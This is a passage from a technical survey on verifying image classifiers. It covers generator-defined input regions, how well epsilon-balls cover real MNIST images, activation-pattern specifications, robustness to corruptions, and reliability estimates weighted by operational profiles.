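Mirman and colleagues built a verifier, ApproxLine, that saves memory by replacing groups of short neighbouring pieces with boxes. Each piece or box keeps a weight equal to its share of the original segment. The total weight of the pieces and boxes that certainly lie on the correct side of the decision boundary is a lower limit on the share of the segment that the classifier labels correctly. Including those that might lie there gives an upper limit. These limits are certain apart from rounding error, unlike an estimate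 from random samples.

The tests of ApproxLine used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes such as "bald" and "young". Each segment joined the latent numbers of two photographs of the same person. Over 100 pairs, the gap between the two limits averaged less than 0.002, and each pair took under 30 seconds. The exact method often ran out of memory, and random sampling often timed out.

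Zonotopes, which many verifiers use for pixel noise, proved nothing in these experiments. A zonotope is convex, so if it contains two images, it also contains their pixel-by-pixel average. The average of a head facing left and the same head facing right is a double exposure that the generator would never produce, but the verifier still has to account for it.

In another test, a generator turned one head from left to right, and ApproxLine proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same at every angle. When the generator gradually added a moustache to one face, 30 attributes stayed the same throughout. The answer to "no beard" stayed the same for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path from the original face to the one with the moustache. Even limits this tight don't show whether the classifier is wrong on the rest of the path, because that depends on whether a moustache counts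 as a beard.

### Giving each change its own direction

Yuan and colleagues point out that a segment between two images may include unwanted changes. A path between two views of a face may also change the person's apparent gender, and a path between a digit and a copy rotated by 30° may pass through a copy rotated by 90°. For some changes, such as a lying dog standing up, the second image may not exist.

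The tool GCert looks for a direction in latent space that produces only the intended change. It computes how fast each pixel changes with each latent number, then uses these rates to find perpendicular directions, one for each independent change. GCert also retrains the generator so that small steps in latent space have small effects on the image. It penalises the generator when an image partway between two latent points differs from the weighted average of the images at those points. The average of two rotated digits looks like a double exposure, so this penalty conflicts with the generator's usual training, which GCert keeps to make the images realistic.

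Each change becomes a straight segment that existing verifiers can handle. On 100 MNIST images, GCert measured how much change each of four networks could tolerate while keeping the same label. The simplest network tolerated an average rotation of 41.1° or shift of 6.5 pixels. A deeper network trained on rotated, shifted and rescaled digits tolerated 90.0° or 9.3 pixels. Each proof took under four seconds. Very high tolerance isn't always desirable, because a 1 turned by 90° is a horizontal dash.

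Yuan and colleagues also compared GCert with DeepG. For rotations of up to 30° in either direction, the average gap between the lower and upper limits on a pixel was 0.075 for GCert and 0.120 for DeepG. However, the two tools enclose different sets of images, because DeepG computes rotations from a formula and GCert produces images with a generator.

Yuan and colleagues checked the segments with 10,000 comparisons covering rotation and other geometric changes, and no image between two end points had changed more than the end points themselves. This supports the claim that the segments contain nothing extra. But a proof about rotation must also cover every rotated version of the digit, and the comparisons don't test whether every real rotation appears on the segments.

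GCert can also cover changes in weather. One generator added rain or fog to dashboard-camera pictures, and a fast, incomplete verifier tried to prove that a steering network would not change its decision. The verifier succeeded on 96.2% of 500 images with light fog and 61.7% with heavy fog. The other proofs may have failed because the network changed its decision or because the verifier's bounds were too loose.

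### Learning a change from pairs of images

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, used a conditional VAE, which takes a particular image $x$ as well as latent numbers and draws altered versions of it. The region to prove is

$$S(x) = \{\,G(x,\; \mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x)) \;:\; \|z\| \le \delta\,\},$$

where two further networks give the usual latent numbers for $x$, $\mu(x)$, and their spread, $\sigma(x)$. A larger $\delta$ allows a stronger change.

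One approach keeps the sigmoids in the generator and improves the verifier. The verifier first encloses each S-shaped curve between two straight lines. If this produces a counterexample, the verifier checks whether its values lie on the true curves. If they don't, the counterexample is false, and the verifier adds a bent line that excludes it and tries again. For sheared MNIST digits and the smallest pair of networks, this raised the average largest provable $\delta$ from 0.139 to 0.157 and the average running time from about 8 to 84 seconds.

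The table shows how many of the first 100 correctly labelled test images the verifier proved robust, for classifiers with ordinary training.

| Dataset | Change | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.2$ | $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST | Blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
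| MNIST | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The rows are hard to compare because each generator has its own scale for $\delta$, so $\delta = 0.2$ might be a strong shear but a faint change in brightness. Comparing classifiers on the same generator avoids this problem. On MNIST at $\delta = 0.1$, the verifier proved 62.4% of images robust for the ordinary classifier, 73.8% for one trained on pixel attacks, and 86.6% for one trained on images altered by a learned model of the change.

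Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator. They suggest that a person look at each counterexample. If the image is a plausible foggy photograph, the classifier is at fault, but if it is a smear, the generator needs more training.

### Latent regions with a known probability

A latent box has a known probability under the generator, but it may not contain the generator's most typical images. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, AAAI 2026) gives this as a reason not to use VAEs or GANs to restrict a proof to likely inputs. Training a VAE does not ensure that common images lie near the centre of latent space and rare ones at the edge. Neither VAEs nor GANs provide a convenient way to calculate the probability density of a given image.

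VeriFlow uses a flow, a generator that can also run backwards. Every image corresponds to exactly one list of latent numbers, so a tester can check whether a real photograph lies inside the chosen region. VeriFlow also stretches space by the same factor $k$ everywhere. If $F$ is the flow and $p_B$ the density of the latent numbers, the density of an image is

$$p(F(z)) = \frac{p_B(z)}{k}.$$

Dividing every density by the same constant does not change their order, so the flow maps the densest part of latent space to the densest set of images. Abu Zaid and colleagues choose a latent distribution whose density depends only on $|z_1| + \dots + |z_n|$. The densest region holding, say, 90% of the probability is then the set of points where this sum is below some limit. The region's flat sides and the flow's ReLUs both suit verifiers. The tester can also set the limit so that the region contains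 90% of a held-out set of real images.

The region may still include images that the flow would hardly ever sample, because an image can have high density without being typical, as the uniform grey image showed. A flow also needs as many latent numbers as pixels (784 for MNIST), which loses the advantage of a small input.

Abu Zaid and colleagues trained a flow on handwritten 0s. The sums of the latent numbers had almost the expected distribution, but other tests showed that the numbers were not spread evenly in all directions. They conclude that the region covers the real 0s well but probably also includes some images unlike any 0. They used a verifier to check whether a small classifier with 91% accuracy was robust at $\epsilon = 0.001$ around every image in the region. One proof took 3.7 seconds, about as long as 160 to 170 proofs around single images.

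However, the verifier behaved erratically with the joined networks, so the experiment covered only a small box containing less than 1% of the intended region. The running time may therefore be optimistic, and the experiment does not prove robustness for 0s in general.

### Replacing the camera of a taxiing aircraft

Some perception networks estimate a quantity, such as position, instead of naming an object. For these networks, a generator can supply the missing specification. If the generator draws the view from a given position, that position is the correct answer for the resulting image. The proof then doesn't require a sample image or a definition of what a road looks like in pixels.

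In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* (2020), Serrano, Sylla and Warren tried this with a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. They trained a decoder on 10,000 simulator images of 16 by 16 pixels to draw the view from a given distance $d$ and angle $\theta$. They then divided the possible distances and angles into a grid of 400 cells. For each cell, a verifier tries to prove that the estimate is always within 0.25 metres of $d$. Any counterexample it finds is a specific distance and angle, which an engineer can use without looking at the picture.

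*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), by Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso, Christopher Strong and Mykel Kochenderfer at Stanford, applies the idea to an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A different Katz led the work on Reluplex.

A camera on the wing takes a picture, which software shrinks to 8 by 16 grey pixels. A network estimates two quantities from these 128 numbers: the aircraft's distance $p$ from the centreline in metres, and the angle $\theta$ between its heading and the runway in degrees. The steering angle follows from the estimates:

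$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta.$$

To replace the camera, Katz and her co-authors trained a conditional GAN on pictures from a flight simulator. Its inputs are $p$, $\theta$ and two latent numbers, which account for differences between pictures taken from the same position and heading. Joining the GAN to the controller gives a network that outputs a steering angle, so the verifier handles four free inputs instead of 128 pixels.

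The proof also has to cover what happens over time, since a small steering error matters only if it takes the aircraft off the runway. It works as follows:

1. Divide all combinations of $p$ and $\theta$ into small cells.
2. For each cell, compute limits on the steering angle that hold for every position and heading in the cell and every allowed value of the latent numbers.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach in the next time step.
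4. Repeat from those cells, and check that none of them is off the runway.

For example, suppose the aircraft is 5 metres from the centreline and parallel to it. With perfect estimates, the steering angle is $-3.7°$. At 5 metres per second, with 5 metres between the front and rear wheels, the aircraft turns towards the centreline at about 3.7° per second. If the verifier can show only that the steering angle lies between $-5°$ and $-2°$, the proof has to keep every cell the aircraft could reach by turning at 2° to 5° per second. The error from loose bounds therefore accumulates, and the set of reachable cells can grow to include some off the runway even if the real aircraft would never go there.

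Katz and her co-authors proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre for the images their generator can produce. They measured the generator's recall on simulator images to estimate how much it misses.

The 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe reuses the taxiing network. It also includes a benchmark in which a conditional GAN generates the view from a car with another vehicle ahead, given the distance to that vehicle and a few latent numbers. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier has to prove that this estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. The second network is the GAN's own discriminator, which learned to estimate distance while the generator was being trained. The two may therefore share errors that an independently trained network would not, so a proof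 that they agree is weak evidence that the estimates would be accurate on real photographs.

### Changes that the generator never learned

Each of these proofs about generated images depends on the generator, and the verifier cannot check whether the generator's images match the world. Yuan and colleagues state that GCert cannot certify a change that is absent from the generator's training data. In their example, an attacker fools a face recogniser with pictures of open eyes, but the generator was trained only on closed ones, so a proof over every image the generator can produce would not cover the attack.

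They reply that no verifier guarantees properties it did not check, and that users can add the missing images to the training data. In their experience, a few dozen images are enough to cover a new kind of change. But somebody first has to notice what is missing. If the taxiing generator had been trained only on pictures of a dry runway in daylight, the proof would not apply on a wet evening, even though the controller would still be steering the aircraft.

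## How much of the space of real images do the checked regions cover?

Proofs over generated images can cover a digit as it turns or thickens, but most published proofs cover epsilon-balls around images from a dataset. On MNIST, these balls contain almost no real digits except the ones at their centres. Their size is limited because the classifier fails somewhere inside a larger ball, and a large enough ball includes images of a different digit.

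### A test image that no provable ball can reach

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2023) illustrates the problem with three images. The first is an MNIST test image of a 1. The second is its nearest neighbour among the training images, also a 1, at an L-infinity distance of 0.5294, or 135 of the 255 grey levels. The third is an altered copy of that training image, only 0.2 away, which the network labels as 8.

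A sound verifier can prove robustness in a ball around the training image only if the ball contains no adversarial example, so the radius must be below 0.2. The ball would need a radius of at least 0.5294 to contain the test image, so a faster verifier or more time would not help.

A more robust network would not solve the problem either. Every ball of radius 0.5294 contains the uniform mid-grey image, so a classifier could be correct and robust at that radius only for images of a single digit.

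Shifting a stroke by one pixel or rotating it slightly turns some pixels from black to white. Two neatly written 1s can therefore be much further apart in pixel values than a 1 and a copy of it covered in faint speckle.

Geng and colleagues report that balls around the training images cover 0% of the MNIST test images. For every digit, even the two most similar images are much further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. In a follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), Geng, Wang and colleagues found no covered test images at a radius of 0.2.

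Collecting more samples helps very slowly. If the number of neighbours within distance $r$ grows like $r^{12}$, in line with the estimated dimension of MNIST, then bringing the nearest neighbour from 0.5294 down to 0.2 takes

$$\left(\frac{0.5294}{0.2}\right)^{12} \approx 118{,}000$$

times as many images, or about seven billion instead of 60,000. This is a rough figure, since it treats one pair of images as typical and assumes that distances shrink smoothly as the dataset grows.

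The 0% figure does not undermine most of this research, which did not offer the balls as a proof about unseen images. Huang and colleagues defined safety at one given image, so their result concerns the network's decision on that image. Certified accuracy only estimates how often the network will be robust around a new image, so the balls already checked do not need to cover that image. No proof applies to the new image until somebody runs the verifier on it.

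The objection does refute the stronger claim that a network "verified on MNIST" has a proof covering digits in general. The proofs cover only a list of digits and noisy copies of them.

### How far apart the classes are

The balls in use are smaller than necessary. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes. The SVHN value excludes three images that were duplicates or very noisy.

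| Dataset | Usual radius in experiments | Smallest distance between classes | Half of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

If the balls around all the images have the same radius, balls of different classes do not overlap as long as that radius is less than half the smallest distance between images of different classes. Half that distance is larger than the usual radius in all four datasets, by a factor of 1.5 for SVHN and 3.7 for MNIST.

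Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier then exists. Let $r$ be half the smallest distance between classes, and give each picture the label of the class with the closest image. Any picture less than $r$ away from a 7 is more than $r$ away from every image of another digit, because otherwise the two digits would be less than $2r$ apart. The classifier therefore labels every picture in the ball of radius $r$ around the 7 as a 7.

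This counters the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict, which other researchers had proposed because robust training usually lowers accuracy. But the classifier in the proof requires the complete set of images in each class, and nobody has that set, which is why there is no specification. The measurements come from finite datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that images of different classes may be closer together in the full distribution, though they expect such pairs to be too rare to appear in test sets.

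The proof also doesn't show how to train such a network. The three most robust training methods that Yang and colleagues examined all did much better on training images than on test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses that they need a lot of training data.

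Even with this ideal classifier, the balls would not reach the test image of the 1. If all MNIST images share one radius, it has to stay below 0.368, and the test image is 0.5294 away.

### Balls in which the true label changes

A ball of radius 0.3 fits comfortably within the gap between MNIST classes. People nevertheless see different digits inside some of these balls.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for images $x^*$ in the ball around a test image $x$ that people read as a different digit from $x$ but the network labels the same as $x$. These are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples. If a network is locally robust at $x$, it makes this reversed mistake on every image in the ball that people read as another digit.

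To build such images, a program tried small rotations and shifts to find the closest training image of a different digit, then changed the test image to resemble it as much as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also changed 50 test images by hand, in an editor that kept the changes within the radius. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with ordinary digits. An image's label counted as changed if at least 70% of the people who judged it agreed on the same new digit.

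| Radius | Images changed by | Share that people read as a different digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

All of the people agreed on 98 of the 100 ordinary digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

These figures are lower limits, since a better search might find a changed digit in more of the balls. The 21% figure first appeared in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same five researchers.

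The developers of one of the networks tested had proved that it labels at least 87% of MNIST test images correctly throughout the ball of radius 0.4. Consistent with the proof, it returned the original digit for 96 of the 100 images the program made at that radius. But it agreed with the people on only 63% of those images, and on only 12% of the images changed by hand. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct. The fault is in the specification, which assumes that every image in the ball shows the original digit.

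Networks trained to be robust did worse on these images than an ordinary network. Where the program had changed the digit within a radius of 0.3, the ordinary network agreed with the people on 33% of images, and a network trained against PGD attacks at that radius agreed on none. This comparison used only about 20 images. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks against PGD at radii from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the training radius grew. Even training at radii below 0.1 made networks more prone to this mistake than ordinary training did.

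Jacobsen and colleagues give a simple example of how a network becomes too stable. A classifier could first round every pixel to black or white, with the cut at 0.5. A black pixel could then rise to 0.49 with no effect, so the classifier would be highly robust on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. If someone drew the missing strokes of a 4 onto a 1 in grey at 0.49, a person would see a 4 with some pale strokes, but rounding would turn the picture back into the original 1.

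The same problem limits the theorem about separated classes. If the ideal classifier is built from the images in the dataset, it gives one label to the whole ball of radius 0.3 around every MNIST image, so it mislabels the changed digits that Tramèr and colleagues found there. The classes in MNIST are well separated because the dataset contains centred, tidied digits and leaves out most of the ambiguous ones that a person could still read.

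Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a replacement for the L-infinity norm that agrees with human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task. Under such a distance, images of the same class would always be closer than images of different classes, so a program with one labelled example of each class could label any new image correctly by picking the closest example.

A tester therefore has to choose a radius, and every choice has a drawback. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that turns $x$ into an image of another class. A radius above $\varepsilon^*(x)$ requires the classifier to mislabel some images. A radius below it avoids this but leaves out many larger harmless changes, such as a one-pixel shift. Testers also normally use one radius for all images, although $\varepsilon^*(x)$ differs from image to image.

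The usual radii for photographs are much smaller, but they may still include images that people would label differently. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and a pattern of size 16/255 that made a cat look like a shower curtain. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied how CIFAR-10 classifiers improve with more data and computation. They predict that accuracy under L-infinity attacks will level off at about 90%, compared with a record of just over 70% at the time. In a small study, they asked people to label attack images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. They attribute this to attack images that no longer show the original class. If the estimate is right, a classifier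 that scored 100% on this test would have to match the test's labels on images that people would label differently.

### Regions defined by which neurons are active

Geng and colleagues propose describing a class by the network's own units instead of by a ball around a sample image. Two handwritten 1s may be far apart in pixel values and still activate nearly the same ReLUs. Their specification for a digit is a neuron activation pattern, which lists the ReLUs that must be on and those that must be off, and leaves the rest free.

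They obtain the pattern for the digit 1 by counting:

1. Run every training image of a 1 through the trained network, and record which ReLUs are on.
2. Choose a share $\delta$, such as 99%.
3. If a ReLU is on for at least that share of the images, add it to the "on" list. If it is off for at least that share, add it to the "off" list.

An image follows the pattern if every listed ReLU is in its required state. A verifier tries to prove that the network classifies all inputs that follow the pattern as 1, whether or not they lie near a training image. Fixing these ReLUs makes the proof easier because the verifier need not split on them.

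The two-pixel network from the earlier comparison of verifiers shows how large such a region can be. Its second ReLU, $h_2$, is off for every image with $x_1 \le x_2$. The margin there is $m = h_1 + 1 \ge 1$, so the network gives the same label to half of the plane. The ball around the sample $(1, 0)$ could not extend beyond a radius of 0.5. But the half-plane also contains inputs such as $(-1000, 1000)$, which the proof covers only because the network treats them the same way.

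Changing $\delta$ trades coverage against precision. The table shows how many MNIST test images follow the patterns, and its last two columns give the totals for all ten digits.

| Share $\delta$ | 1s that follow the pattern for 1, out of 1,135 | Other digits that follow the pattern for 1 | Images that follow their own digit's pattern, out of 10,000 | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
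|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 99% | 959 | 0 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 95% | 456 | 0 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 90% | 126 | 0 | 778 | 0 |

A lower $\delta$ puts more ReLUs on the lists, so fewer images meet all the conditions. With $\delta$ at 99%, the verifier Marabou proved that every input following the pattern for 1 gets the label 1. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 follow that pattern, so the paper's headline figure of 84% applies only to that digit. Over all ten digits, the 99% patterns cover 78% of the test images, but the paper does not report an equally general proof for the other nine. For one test image of a 9, Marabou found an input that followed the 99% pattern for 9 but that the network labelled as 4.

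The 100% patterns cover more images but are too loose to verify. Geng and colleagues searched for failures among images that follow the 100% pattern for the digit 1 and lie within 0.2 of the training image in their illustration. Marabou ruled out two of the nine wrong digits, found counterexamples for four, and ran out of time on the other three.

They also tried the method on a small CIFAR-10 network, using seven images on which the network was known not to be robust. Combining a 90% pattern with a ball of radius 0.12 gave a proof for three of the seven. Each proof excluded only one of the nine wrong labels, and the paper gives no coverage figures for CIFAR-10.

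### Smaller patterns that cover more

Many of the listed ReLUs are unnecessary. Geng and colleagues (2024) start from the 99% pattern, free one ReLU at a time, and rerun the verifier. If the proof still succeeds, the ReLU stays free. They tried this on an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons.

| Digit | ReLUs listed at the start | Test images covered | ReLUs listed at the end | Test images covered | Verifier runs |
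|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 71.5% | 480 | 98.8% | 751 |
| 1 | 745 | 70.1% | 491 | 98.6% | 745 |
| 4 | 712 | 75.2% | 506 | 97.5% | 712 |

The starting coverage for the digit 1 is 70% here and 84% in the 2023 paper, although both describe a 99% pattern for an MNIST network of this size. The final patterns may not be as small as possible, because a ReLU stays on the list whenever the verifier takes more than five minutes.

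A quicker version frees random groups of ReLUs at once. It needed only 25 to 33 verifier runs and still covered about 93% of the test images for these digits. Another version uses adversarial examples to find ReLUs that must stay in the pattern. If an adversarial example differs from the pattern at only one listed ReLU, freeing that ReLU would add the example to the region.

None of this works yet on networks of ordinary size. For VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, the 2024 paper could only estimate patterns in the 8,192 neurons of the last, fully connected layers, because no verifier could check them. The patterns covered about 40% of the training images in their class. They rejected every adversarial example in the test, which is encouraging, but this result comes from a search and not a proof.

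Coverage is incomplete even when the inputs have a meaning. For one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the 2024 paper measures coverage of the region where the advice is "weak left". Balls around three reference points cover 4.2% of that region, and the best pattern covers 32.4%.

### A specification that comes from the network under test

In the 2023 paper, Geng and colleagues suggest that their pattern is, to some extent, "a reasonable machine-checkable definition of digit 1". A definition should make it possible to find the network's mistakes, but this one can't, because the pattern records how the network itself responds to 1s. Suppose the network confuses steep 7s with 1s because they switch on the same ReLUs. Those 7s then follow the pattern for 1, and the proof still succeeds, because it shows only that the network labels everything in the pattern as 1, including those 7s.

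In a mild example from the paper, a test image that MNIST labels as a 7 follows the network's pattern for 1. No test image of another digit follows the 99% pattern, so this one must follow the looser 100% pattern, which eight such images follow and which Marabou could not prove. The counts therefore don't support the caption, which describes the pattern as verified. Geng and colleagues argue that MNIST mislabels several images of this kind and that a person would agree with the network. That may be true of these images, but someone had to look at them to find out, because neither the pattern nor the proof could have shown whether the labels were wrong.

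The coverage figure also means less than it seems to, because checking whether a new image follows the pattern requires running the network on it, which already gives the label. The proof adds a guarantee that every other input with the same pattern gets the same label. It doesn't guarantee this for images close to the new one, since a small change to the pixels can switch a listed ReLU and take the image out of the pattern. The network still labels the adversarial example at distance 0.2 as 8, but that example is outside the pattern.

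A system could use this by refusing to answer when an image follows no pattern. With the 99% patterns, it would refuse about 22% of the MNIST test images. Regions defined by a generator avoid the circularity because the generator is a separate network, but they depend on how well it generates images.

### Weather, blur and unfamiliar objects

The changes that most often cause problems in real camera images lie outside every commonly used ball. Brightening a photograph by 0.2 moves it a distance of 0.2, more than six times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.031. Blurring a white line one pixel wide evenly over three pixels lowers its brightness from 1 to a third, a distance of 0.67. A small change of viewpoint moves edges by several pixels, so the distance can be close to 1.

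Proofs don't cover these changes, so we can only hope that a network robust to speckle is also robust to fog. Researchers measure robustness to such changes on sets of altered images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes the best-known set, ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. A score on these sets is ordinary accuracy on fixed images, with no search for the worst case and no proof.

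The evidence is mixed on whether robustness to adversarial changes carries over to other changes in an image. In 2019, Dong Yin and co-authors found that training on adversarial examples made CIFAR-10 classifiers better at recognising images with noise and many kinds of blur, but worse on images with fog or reduced contrast. They explain that noise alters fine detail from pixel to pixel, as adversarial changes mostly do, and a network can learn to ignore that detail. The network then relies more on broad areas of light and dark, which fog and reduced contrast alter.

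Recent studies rarely test this question directly. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) uses CIFAR-10-C to evaluate networks trained on adversarial examples. Its method beats the others at every severity, but every network compared had adversarial training, so the result doesn't show how much that training helped. *AR2* (2025), which repairs networks that fail on corrupted images, treats robustness to attacks and to common corruptions as separate properties with separate benchmarks. The leaderboard project *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) scores networks under attack and analyses changes in the data as a further question.

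*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) suggests that robustness can be very specific to the kind of corruption. Vision transformers with additional training on blurred images became better at recognising other blurred images, and those trained on noisy images became better at noisy ones, but training on either kind made almost no difference to results on the other. This evidence is indirect, because the models were trained on corrupted images and not on the worst images in a ball. But if training on blur doesn't help with noise, there is little reason to assume that a proof of robustness to speckle is evidence of robustness to snow.

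Tests of transfer can also make a method look better than it is if the new corruptions resemble the old ones. *BIRD* (2025) trains student networks using teacher networks trained on 15 of the ImageNet-C corruptions, then tests the students on the remaining four. Those four include Gaussian blur and speckle noise, while the 15 include four other kinds of blur and three other kinds of noise.

Algorithms can add fog to an existing photograph but cannot show the same object from behind, so researchers collect new photographs for changes like that. *OOD-CV* (2021) groups real images by what has changed, such as the object's shape or texture, its surroundings, or the weather. Even when Benjamin Recht and co-authors followed the original procedure to assemble new ImageNet test images in 2019, the accuracy of existing classifiers dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points. The same year, Andrei Barbu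 and co-authors published ObjectNet, whose photographs show household objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds. They reported a 40 to 45% drop in accuracy compared with other benchmarks.

Objects missing from the classifier's list of labels are a different problem. A digit classifier might return 8 for every image in the ball around a letter B. A verifier could then prove that the classifier is locally robust at that image, even though none of its labels is correct.

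## Can results around samples support a safety claim about a system in use?

Certified accuracy describes only the images checked, but the safety of a car or an aircraft depends on the images it encounters in use and on how the rest of the system responds to a wrong label. Researchers have tried to connect certified accuracy to safety by weighting each region by how often its images occur in use, by checking every image as it arrives, and by proving properties that hold only while a monitor raises no alarm. These methods can supply part of the evidence for a safety claim. Local robustness alone is not sufficient under either the international standard on formal methods or Europe's proposed aviation rules.

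### Weighting regions by how often they occur

Software engineers use the term operational profile for the probability distribution of the inputs that a program will receive in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, use it to define the probability $\lambda$ that a classifier mislabels the next image:

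$$\lambda = \int I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx.$$

Here $\mathrm{Op}$ is the operational profile, and $I(x)$ is 1 if the classifier mislabels $x$ and 0 otherwise. They divide the input space into $m$ small cells, which turns the integral into a sum:

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i.$$

$\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the chance that the next image falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of inputs in that cell whose predicted label differs from the true label.

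Suppose, for illustration, that a traffic-sign classifier meets only three kinds of image.

| Condition | Share mislabelled | Share of images on road A | Share of images on road B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.1% | 90% | 75% |
| Rain | 2% | 9% | 5% |
| Night | 20% | 1% | 20% |

On road A, $\lambda$ is $0.09\% + 0.18\% + 0.20\%$, or about 0.5%. On road B the same classifier has a $\lambda$ of about 4.2%, so a failure rate means little without the conditions of use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, warn that testers who ignore the profile may spend their budget finding adversarial examples that the system would almost never meet.

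The estimate takes four steps:

1. Choose a cell radius smaller than half the smallest distance between images of different classes, so that each cell should have only one true label.
2. Fit a smooth probability density to recorded images, and read off $\mathrm{Op}_i$ for each cell. The images need no labels for this step.
3. Draw random points in each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
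4. Multiply, add up, and combine the statistical errors into an upper confidence limit on $\lambda$.

The result depends on several assumptions. The recorded images must represent future use, but developers usually collect training data with similar numbers of each class. Every input in a cell must be equally likely, which in pixel space means that images differ by random speckle. The errors in the separate estimates must be independent, which Zhao and colleagues admit is hard to justify. If a cell contains no recorded image, its "true" label is the classifier's own majority vote over random points in the cell.

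The first three datasets in the table consist of points in a square. The first comes from a challenge that Siemens Mobility set. For the image datasets, Zhao and colleagues used a VAE to compress each MNIST image to 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image to 16. They then divided each of these smaller spaces into cells and checked only the most probable cells.

| Data | Cells checked | Test error | Average over cells, unweighted | Estimate of $\lambda$ |
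|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial points, sparse | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial points, dense | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 170,000 | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23,000 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

Zhao and colleagues take the low averages in the first three rows as a sign that those networks are robust. But if the test points came from the operational profile, the test error is a direct estimate of $\lambda$, and for the sparse points it is almost ten times higher than their estimate. The majority vote probably explains much of the gap, because when the classifier gets an entire empty cell wrong, the method records that cell as entirely right. The confidence limit covers only sampling error, so it does not account for this mistake. For the Siemens points, the limit is 0.4899%, barely above the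 estimate of 0.4891%.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) revised the method for images. They draw recorded images at random, check a pixel ball around each, and weight each result by the image's estimated density. This seems to count frequency twice. Suppose that 80% of images are of a common kind with a 1% error rate and 20% are of a rare kind with a 10% error rate, so the true rate is 2.8%. A random draw already contains about four common images for every rare one. If the two kinds fill regions of equal size, weighting by density raises that ratio to 16 to 1 and lowers the estimate to 1.5%.

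Proofs fit poorly into this scheme. Dong and colleagues suggest that when a verifier proves only part of a cell, the tester could count the rest as failures. For MNIST they use a radius of 0.3. A proof for a ball of radius 0.299 at the centre of such a cell would cover

$$\left(\frac{0.299}{0.3}\right)^{784} \approx 7\%$$

of its volume, so the tester would have to record a failure rate of 93%. A proof at radius 0.1 would cover a share of about $10^{-374}$. Random sampling avoids this difficulty, but it measures how often speckle causes an error, and says little about an attacker who looks for the worst image in the cell.

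### From a failure rate to a safety case

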